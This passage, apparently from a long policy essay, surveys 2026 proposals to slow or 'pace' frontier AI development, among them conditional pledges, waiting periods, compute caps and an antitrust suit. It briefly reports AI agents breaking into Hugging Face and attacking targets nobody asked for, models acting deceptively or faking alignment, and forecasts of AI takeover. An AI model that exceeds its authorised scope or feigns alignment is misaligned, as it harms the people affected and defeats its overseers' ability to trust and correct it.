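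This should be easier for companies to accept than a halt, because computers that serve customers earn money. The institute expects that "paced" research might still improve AI much faster than today, and mainly wants to avoid jumps like the one in Mythos's hacking ability every week or day.

The proposal doesn't specify where the thresholds should lie, but its examples include a set rate of capability improvement, an efficient AI-developed method for breaking a widely used encryption system, and misalignment incidents that together cause a certain amount of harm. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would write guidelines with advice from companies and outside evaluators. Passing a threshold would lead officials to *consider* moving resources, so even the trigger would not be automatic.

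The incentives are the least developed part. The guidelines are supposed to explain how to move researchers and computers while keeping companies commercially viable. Beyond that, the closest thing to an incentive is a proposal for CAISI to contract with companies to support safety work, for instance by subsidizing computing power for alignment teams. The institute recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, and acknowledges that managing a response to automated research would probably take much more. It puts the price of a rack-scale AI system at over $3 million, so $84 million would buy fewer than 28. A company that expected automated research to put it ahead of everyone else would need a much better offer, or a legal requirement.

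### Whether the agreement is real

A conditional pledge works well when people disagree about whether something will happen, since both sides can wait and see. It helps much less when they disagree about what to do once it happens. Two people can both sign "stop if automated research becomes dangerous" while one means "stop unless the company shows it is safe" and the other means "stop if somebody shows it is dangerous".

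Anthropic has already been between those two positions on the risk from biological and chemical weapons. It adopted stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this the "grey zone" and thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade the world to act. In a grey zone, worried and doubtful signatories will disagree about whether the condition has been met, and each can sincerely claim to be keeping the agreement.

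The early policies also left it unclear whether a company had to stop if its rivals did not. METR suggested in 2023 that a developer might continue in some scenarios if rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had tried every other way to prevent them, as long as it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky stated the general promise without that exception and discussed escape clauses separately. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued about what such wording had meant. Karnofsky replied that his writing had always relied on government policy rather than voluntary action. A commenter thought it would be odd to read "if needed, we will delay" as including an unstated exception for competition. Both readings are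 reasonable. Supporters had apparently agreed on the wording without agreeing on whether it applied when rivals kept going, which is when it would matter most.

The pledges also never fully satisfied the people most worried about AI. METR edited its 2023 proposal within a month, after readers objected that it might seem to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, reliable global pause. Karnofsky conceded in 2024 that the framework was unlikely to be cautious enough for people who consider the risks huge and imminent. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already met, or nearly met, pause conditions that people might have written in 2020.

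Numerical triggers make it harder to postpone the dispute. "An eightfold fall in training needs within 18 months" leaves less room for argument than "dangerous", though Forethought still has to judge whether AI is "plausibly" the cause. But numbers also seem to make agreement harder. Forethought could attach a pause to a specific figure because it was publishing its own rough proposal and didn't need anyone else to agree. Participants from different countries at the workshop behind Clymer and colleagues' paper reached general agreement on thresholds, but those thresholds are non-binding. The Institute for Progress left its numbers to a future industry-wide process.

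Negotiators could test fairly easily whether they agree on a trigger by asking both sides, before they sign, what the company must do in a hard case. Suppose progress is 2.5 times as fast as before, the company's own staff are split on whether AI is the reason, and a rival is three months behind. If the two sides give different answers, they have not yet agreed on a trigger.

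## The case for slowing only when rivals are bound too

Many people at AI companies think that a company with a rival three months behind should slow down only if the rival has to slow down too. They argue that a company that stops alone loses its lead and much of its influence over how others build AI, and the least careful company then sets the pace.

A company that pauses alone can delay the frontier by no more than the length of its lead. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and stops for six months. The rival catches up after three months and keeps going, so every later advance arrives three months late, and the company that paused ends up three months behind. A pause by a company in second place doesn't delay the frontier at all. All of this assumes that the rival's speed stays the same, which may be wrong if the rival was partly copying the leader.

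Influence is harder to measure. In the second of two essays on pacing, Amodei says Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top" on safety. When candidates accept a job because of one of the company's safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After hearing this from a few candidates, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Amodei thinks this works best for the company in front, though it works to some extent from behind, and admits that being in front speeds up the whole field. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also drawing others into a race to build superintelligence, and need not lead that race to spread good practices. Amodei's evidence is personal experience, so it is hard to say how much influence a company would lose by dropping to second place.

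The companies may be in a milder situation than the prisoner's dilemma Axios described. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing even when it knows that everyone else has slowed down, so an agreement needs penalties. Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did so, which suggests that it would prefer a joint slowdown to winning the race. If all the leading companies feel that way, they mainly need a reliable way to check on each other, but if even one of them doesn't, they need a law.

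### The employees' letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers warn that automated research might speed up AI development until nobody can understand or control the results. They say society may then need the option to buy time, but "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to back an international effort to create the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

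The signers asked for the means to slow down later. They didn't ask anyone to slow down now or promise to do anything themselves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a signer, said that most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). On this reading, "pacing" means limiting a future acceleration, and AI progress might never fall below its 2026 speed.

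The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. A week later it had more than 1,300, according to Gottheimer (2026) in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, supported the letter and called for mandatory rules.

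By a rough count that Mowshowitz cites, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These are small shares, but they include many senior people:

- Amodei, Jack Clark, chief science officer Jared Kaplan and other co-founders of Anthropic
- OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen
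- Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan
- Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao

Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing, which matters for a plan that needs every leading developer to take part.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, as Axios reported. Their support makes the letter stronger evidence of what the companies would accept, but weaker evidence of independent alarm among their staff.

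### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

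Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how stronger ones might misbehave. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan's first step, admitting embedded evaluators, is the only one of the three that a company can take by itself, and Anthropic has done so. Amodei calls it the key step for verifying any promise about pace. The second step needs agreement among companies in democratic countries, and the third needs agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments, though the steps don't have to happen strictly in order.

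The second essay, of November 30, turns much of this into an outline for American law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarizes its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. The government can block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company.
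- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A new model has to wait before it can help to improve future ones.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Once models reach set levels of ability, the law blocks their training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

The last principle would write a conditional slowdown into law. The obligation resembles the promise Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February, except that it would also bind Anthropic's competitors. This fits the view that such a promise makes sense only when everyone has to keep it, though it is also convenient for Anthropic.

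The November outline goes well beyond Anthropic's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which listed automated research as a danger but did not propose limiting how fast it could proceed. The June proposal recommended that the government be able to block or deter dangerous deployments, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. It covered models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, made by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

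Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with both. Without these conditions, a company could support a weak federal law to get rid of stronger state ones.

### The 60-to-90-day waiting period

The speed limit is the most novel of the five principles. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the proposal in full. It would work roughly like this:

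1. A company trains a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". Minor updates would apparently be exempt.
2. For the next 60 to 90 days, nobody may use that model to make future frontier models more capable. As worded, the rule would still let the company sell the model, use it for safety research, and continue capabilities research with its older models.
3. A qualified government agency may extend the period substantially.
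4. When the period ends, the model can join the research. The next significantly stronger model then has a waiting period of its own.

Amodei found it hard to decide where to draw a line, because AI can help with AI research to any degree. At one end, companies have for years used models to write data-filtering code and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other, a future model might build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Under a ban on "too much" automation, somebody would have to decide how much help is too much in thousands of different tasks.

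The waiting period avoids that decision by restricting the newest models instead of particular tasks. Researchers can automate as much of their work as they like, provided they do it with a model that has finished its wait. That puts a minimum on the time between one generation of self-improving models and the next. The table shows how many generations could follow one another in a year if each built the next one and no work happened during the wait:

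| Time to build the next generation | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The faster the loop would otherwise run, the more the rule slows it. A 60-day wait cuts the number of generations per year by about 40% if each takes 90 days to build, and by 86% if each takes 10 days. However fast AI research became, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four.

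The real effect would be smaller, since older models would keep working during the wait. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Lifland calls that assumption generous. He finds the idea promising but thinks the period should be longer.

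The assumption matters because Amodei's version covers only models that are "significantly" more capable. A company could improve its model by 5% every two weeks and argue that no single step was significant, although after a year the model would be about 3.6 times as good on the same measure. The law could deal with this by comparing each new model with the last one that served a full waiting period. Someone would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. It's not obvious, for example, whether an engineer who uses the new model to fix a bug in the training code has broken the rule.

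Another way to bind all American companies is to regulate how they use their computing power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests the government could require each company to devote minimum shares of its computing power to outside customers and to safety research, leaving the rest for improving capabilities. Setting the customers' share at 100% would amount to a pause. Computing power is probably easier to measure than significant improvements, but a company that found more efficient methods could still make fast progress with its remaining share.

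### Who has backed a joint slowdown

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the day the September essay came out, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Parekh lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as another supporter and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI developers use, as a dissenter. Musk's support was perhaps the most surprising, because three months earlier Scientific American had quoted a skeptic of Anthropic's call for a joint pause who said that "Elon Musk would never slow down".

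Agreeing in public takes little commitment, and it's hard to know how many of these leaders would sign a specific limit. Some critics also doubt that they should be the ones to set it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry should not be left to regulate itself. An equal slowdown would keep the leading company ahead, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it.

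Some lawmakers wanted the companies to negotiate anyway. On September 3, nine days before Amodei's essay, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The five signers, from New York, Illinois and California, had led the passage of their states' AI safety laws. They asked that the labs negotiate the framework jointly and that third parties be able to verify it independently.

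They turned to the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not see this as a substitute for legislation. They asked the labs to keep working together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of the race. They left the labs to work out how to demonstrate this and how fast development should go in the meantime.

### The obstacle in competition law

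A request from state legislators does not protect companies from federal competition law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts are especially hostile to rivals who agree to limit what they produce, because customers then get less or pay more. Good intentions are a weak defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous engineering work. People who pay for AI are partly paying for better models, so an agreement to improve models more slowly could resemble a cut in output, though not a standard one.

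Four subscribers to AI services made this argument in a federal lawsuit on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's company is now called, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Huamani, they say the companies agreed to slow down, largely on September 12, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They object to private agreement between competitors, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

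*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs built their case from the companies' public statements. They cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination. They also have Amodei's remark that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The weak point is probably the claim that an agreement exists, since executives who welcome a rival's essay have not obviously agreed to any particular speed or date. But such a case would grow stronger as the companies' pledges became better, because a public promise to slow down if named rivals do the same looks a lot like an offer, which those rivals could accept by matching it.

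A law imposing the speed limit could remove the antitrust risk, because companies could obey it without any agreement among themselves. Congress could instead exempt specified kinds of agreement. A promise by the competition authorities not to prosecute would help less, because private customers could still sue.

Official reactions in the autumn of 2026 were mostly hostile:

- On September 15, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.
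- Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.
- President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".
- In October the administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, as reported in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

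Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360 describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This difference may explain some of the hostility. Officials could let companies discuss how to contain a dangerous model without letting them agree on when to release the next one.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that the politics may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. The administration has also shown it is willing to hold models back when it sees a reason. In the two months before the July letter, it restricted several new systems, and Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Nolan.

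### Waiting for each other

If every company will slow down only once the others do, all of them can keep racing and feel justified. A company that never intended to slow down could say the same things as one that sincerely wants an agreement.

People who hold this view reply that they can do a lot before their rivals are bound. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators and a 14-day waiting period without asking its rivals to go first. Amodei hopes such steps will put pressure on other companies. The steps also test methods that a law could later require. The July signers would add that they went to the government because of the deadlock. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and concluded that the actors had to coordinate.

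This is a fair answer for companies that are already making some sacrifice and have told lawmakers what rules they would accept. Amodei's November essay does this better than the September one, and because it calls for a law, Anthropic can promote it without making a deal with competitors. The answer is much weaker for a company that has only expressed support.

It also doesn't settle what a careful company should do if the law never passes. Amodei considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So even on this view, a company should stop in some circumstances whatever its rivals do, although Anthropic's policy no longer commits it to pausing at any particular point.

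## The case for slowing now instead of waiting for a trigger

A company that waits for a trigger or for its rivals keeps building stronger models in the meantime. Some researchers think this is already too dangerous. Paul Christiano, who advised METR on the first conditional policies in 2023, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

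Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. Governments would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing to China.

People who want to slow down now argue that nobody knows how capable AI must be before it becomes dangerous, and that companies explain triggers away as they get close to reaching them. They also think that work on pledges displaced work on an actual slowdown, and that the delays now being offered are tiny.

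### Stopping short of an unknown line

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligent AI, proposed an international agreement to halt progress toward it. MIRI argues that the world should not wait and pause later, because nobody can predict what level of AI capability would be dangerous and the limit has to be well short of it.

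In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He advises stopping the car, because slowing to 50 km/h doesn't help a driver who can't see the edge.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the dangerous level is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 24 months of progress. A trigger that takes effect after 12 months then has a 50% chance of coming too late. If it takes effect after three months, the chance is 12.5%. By this argument, keeping the chance to 1% would mean stopping within about a week.

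But someone equally uncertain in 2020 would have had to stop then. Uncertainty alone doesn't determine how large the safety margin should be. You also need an estimate of how soon AI might become dangerous, and informed people's estimates differ by years. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, for example, sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years (Decker, *Three Points About AI Safety*, 2026).

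Small changes to a forecasting model can move the dates a lot. The AI Futures Project's median forecast for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work is July 2027. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at one skill, judging whether a result that looks good in testing will be useful in practice. The variant gives February 2029, or June 2027 with the project's own assumption about that skill, so this one assumption accounts for 20 months. This supports MIRI's premise, since a trigger based on such forecasts could easily be more than a year too late, though it could also be more than a year too early.

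Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks stopping too late would be enormously worse than stopping too much. Grace also thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it, because people won't forget about something so useful. This seems right if the chance of catastrophe is more than tiny, but delay also harms people. Amodei recalls that a disease killed his father a few years before doctors could cure it. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position looks like a blunder, whereas pacing lets society go faster or slower as its defenses allow.

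### Conditions that AI has already met

A conditional pledge only works if people act when the condition is met. Supporters of "retroactive" if-then commitments test this by imagining what a cautious person would have written in 2020. One natural pledge would have been to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behavior, or pretended to be aligned. AI models have since done this. They have also met, or nearly met, the other conditions on the supporters' list. One model technically scored too low to meet a condition, but came close enough for people to argue about it.

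On this view, companies should act as if they had made those promises. They should pause at least until safety researchers agree on which safeguards are needed and those safeguards are fully in place. Showing that its models had narrowly missed a condition would not excuse a company from pausing, because companies should stop when a system looks *potentially* dangerous.

The weakness of this argument is that its supporters wrote the conditions after the event, when they could choose ones that AI had already met. Someone in 2020 might also have expected a deceptive model to be close to causing a catastrophe, then found out later that researchers could catch and study many such models. When someone drops a condition, outsiders will often be unable to tell whether they have learned from evidence like this or broken a promise because a pause has become expensive.

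Real pledges provide better evidence. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause nine months before it found that it had met its research threshold. As its models approached or reached the Critical level, OpenAI paused some of its work and then announced that it was rewriting its framework. Both companies' rules became less settled just as they started to matter, though neither case proves bad faith.

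An immediate slowdown avoids this problem because it has no trigger to reinterpret. But it still has to end at some point, and a company under commercial pressure can end it too early.

### Whether pledges displaced a slowdown

When Anthropic announced its new policy in February 2026, some critics said the whole conditional approach had been a mistake. They recalled that about three years earlier, people worried about AI had disagreed over what to ask of policymakers. One camp wanted to tell them that AI was already advancing too fast and that slowing it was the top priority. The other thought this was premature because few officials believed in the danger, and wanted to get them to agree on conditions for slowing AI instead.

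One critic guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and funding moved to plans for slowing AI only once a trigger is met. This included testing groups such as METR and Apollo Research and jobs drafting commitments inside companies and governments. According to the critic, this work produced neither usable tests for the triggers nor binding promises to act on them. The critic argues that the effort should have gone into explaining the danger directly to policymakers and into measures that take effect at once, such as liability for harm, limits on new data centers and taxes on chips.

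A defender of the policies agreed that political will had fallen well short of supporters' hopes. But the defender had seen even less will to slow AI immediately, and thought this counted more strongly against those who had asked for a pause. They also pointed out that testing for dangerous abilities began before conditional pledges and is useful without them.

It is hard to say who is right, because nobody can know how a different strategy in 2023 would have turned out. The critic goes too far in claiming that no company made conditional commitments, given the Seoul promises and Anthropic's original policy, but is right that such commitments have produced very little slowing. But the money spent on testing has helped the case for slowing now. Mowshowitz describes Christiano's new predictions as a prominent reaction to METR's report on Anthropic, which found that AI development there had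 roughly doubled in speed. People who want a pause would have had a weaker argument if no organization had been able to measure that.

### Whether an earlier pause would have wasted time

The defender also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been a bad idea even if governments had agreed to it. Like Amodei, the defender thought the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. A pause would have lost a year of useful learning and, on this view, prevented almost no risk. It might also have used up political support that a later pause would need.

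The AI Futures Project accepts part of this reasoning. In August it argued that time is most valuable late in the process, when going too fast is riskier and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and AI governance.

Critics reasonably reply that most of them wanted governments to slow AI gradually and get better at slowing it, not to pause just once in 2023. An early pause would have been useful mainly because it would have made later ones more likely. One critic thought the ideal time to stop would be when AI had roughly the abilities expected in early 2027, but concluded that the world should try to stop as soon as possible because no government could arrange a global pause by then.

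The argument about weak models is also much less useful against a pause today, because Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. People could still make it every year, since researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. Anyone who makes it therefore has to say when the extra learning stops being worth the extra risk, or they will never pause.

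### How much time the pledged delays buy

Amodei hoped in September that pacing might provide an extra year or two. The measures announced in November would gain much less time, according to forecasts made with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland's estimates are for the first two milestones in the table. The last column is from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence.

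| Waiting period for new models | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland's figures are uncertain medians. The figures for the longer wait generously assume that it covers every small improvement, and those for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining does even less, postponing dangerous capabilities by two to three days in the model, though Lifland suspects that this estimate is slightly too low.

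A waiting period has such a small effect because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Suppose AI's contribution to research speed doubles every six months. A two-month-old model then gives researchers 79% of the speed they would get from the newest one. If the contribution doubles every month, the older model gives them only 25%. So a waiting period slows a company little at first and much more once progress is very fast, which helps explain why the same wait delays the later milestones by more.

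The 14-day wait can matter more than Anthropic's six-week delay, partly because the wait applies to every new frontier model. Anthropic is delaying a single training run once, and its researchers can keep preparing for that run.

Häggström reached a similar conclusion after a cruder calculation. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the point of no return, and all progress stops during each 14-day wait, Anthropic's rule delays that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. The model gives less than half that delay, because progress continues during the waits.

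A stricter rule could also forbid further training during the wait. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) rejects this because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions of a model for testing, and because better methods would accumulate during the wait and cause a larger jump afterwards. In annawang's version, the company registers a fingerprint of the model with an auditor and may use that model only for safety testing until the period ends. Besides delaying the model's use inside the company, the wait guarantees some testing before that use begins.

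All of these estimates come from versions of one model, so they don't confirm one another. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than any number of days, and it seems to count against the pledges. The 20 months that depend on a single assumption of ronbodkin's are several times the largest delay in the table.

### Caps on research computing power

The AI Futures Project proposes gaining time by limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company without a cap uses about two-thirds of its computing power to make models more capable and about a fifth to serve customers.

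On a companion website, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how a company would show that it was obeying:

1. It logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long, and with which model and data.
2. Its staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs. Work that makes models more capable counts toward the cap even if it also makes them safer.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count.
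4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

They admit that the basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company with a 15% cap might be using 21%, or 40% more than the rule allows. It could also pay another firm to generate training data on computers outside the cap.

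It is also hard to separate safety research from capabilities research. The minimum shares that the project suggested in August (for example, 70% for customers and 25% for safety research) could avoid this problem, because the company would have to publish the safety research. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would pay the full cost of the work, and its competitors would also get the results.

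Amodei's November plan would rely partly on a different kind of rule, which holds back models that reach set ability levels until safety catches up. Companies would typically have to make a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. In August the AI Futures Project thought a limit on risk would be the best system if governments ran it well, because it would reward companies for actual safety. But Lifland wrote in December that the group disagrees with Amodei and thinks safety cases are the wrong way to pace AI at the moment.

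The weaknesses that the group had listed in August help to explain its preference for caps:

- Nobody can yet measure the risk well, so the system needs competent outside assessors whom the government listens to.
- Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe.
- A hostile government could use such a subjective standard to punish one company, whereas a cap treats all frontier companies alike.
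- The system would encourage companies to keep risk low in the near term, but might not encourage long-run alignment research.

Even a system that worked might allow a lot of risk. In the group's example, each of three companies is allowed to run a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, which adds up to about 40% over a year and a half. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

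A cap on AI R&D compute doesn't require agreement about how dangerous a model is, and it can start before anyone has met a trigger. The group acknowledged that the main drawback of a constant cap is that it causes most of its delay early, when models are weaker and extra time is less useful. Waiting periods cause most of their delay later, when models are stronger. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) therefore favor combining the two if politics allows. Otherwise, they consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, prefers to restrict which models a company may use internally.

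The economic model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, casts some doubt on whether cutting capabilities research is necessary. In the model, a regulator can take extra computing power for safety research from customers, from capabilities research or from both. Taking it from customers early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

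If this is right, a government could get most of the benefit without slowing AI at all. But the regulator in Gan's model cannot delay any capability beyond a deadline, so the model is little help in assessing the long slowdown that Lifland thinks is necessary. A 51% chance of catastrophe would also be too high to reassure anyone. Larsen and Dean don't think their own proposal is enough either. They expect that AI could still take over after a year's delay, and want governments to use that year to set up an international agreement.

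### Whether a company should stop alone

A company that agrees with all this could stop without waiting for a law. In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued against this in "Against SURA", where SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition. Under it, companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect others to race on, and their employees should quit, including those who work on safety. Countries should also ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries do not.

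Alexander prefers a global pause, "Plan A", but thinks it probably won't happen. The fallback is "Plan C", in which the most careful companies get as far ahead as they can, pause together when AI is about to become really dangerous, and work on safety until the others have almost caught up. Companies that have already stopped can't carry out this plan. Decker, whose post was sponsored by the AI startup Mechanize, agrees. Precautions are expensive, and Decker thinks companies can take them only while they have a lead.

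Plan C depends on how long that lead is. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spend on safety when the time comes. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is a little more hopeful. Both estimates are far short of the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks is needed to make the risk very small.

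Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Buterin sees little practical difference between Plan C and an openly nationalist race, because in both the people who think they are the good guys build dangerous AI first. Buterin judges a strategy by whether the world would be better if everyone used it. Plan C seems to fail this test, since any company can believe that it is the careful one. Alexander replied, in a passage quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, that a mutual pause is the first choice and a pause among the careful companies is the second. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to arrange one.

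Häggström thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Mowshowitz is less absolute and grants that a global pause will probably fail, so a fallback is important. But Mowshowitz expects that reasonable kinds of unilateral stopping would help even Plan C, and thinks it clearly does some good when people quit AI companies and raise the alarm.

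The disagreement is largely about whether other companies would follow one that stopped. A company that stops alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead, so most of the benefit has to come from others stopping too. As an invented example, suppose a broad pause would cut the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, while a careful company losing its lead because nobody followed would raise it by 2. Stopping alone is then worth it if the chance of setting off a broad pause is above 1 in 11. Somebody who thinks the careful companies are much safer than their rivals would want that chance to be far higher. Nobody has good evidence about how likely others are to follow, because no leading company has tried stopping alone.

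In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company stops its frontier training and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and moves the staff to alignment and products. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. If competitors don't follow, it resumes training.

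The company would lose some of its lead this way, but not its place in the industry. Irving also disputes that a conditional promise must be easier to get from a company than a pause. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies rarely do. Irving's pause has some of the same problem, because the company still has to decide when its rivals have failed to follow, but it makes that decision after it has stopped. The pause would need a minimum length and a stated test of what counts as following. Otherwise, the company could give up after a few weeks and blame everyone else.

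## The case against slowdown pledges

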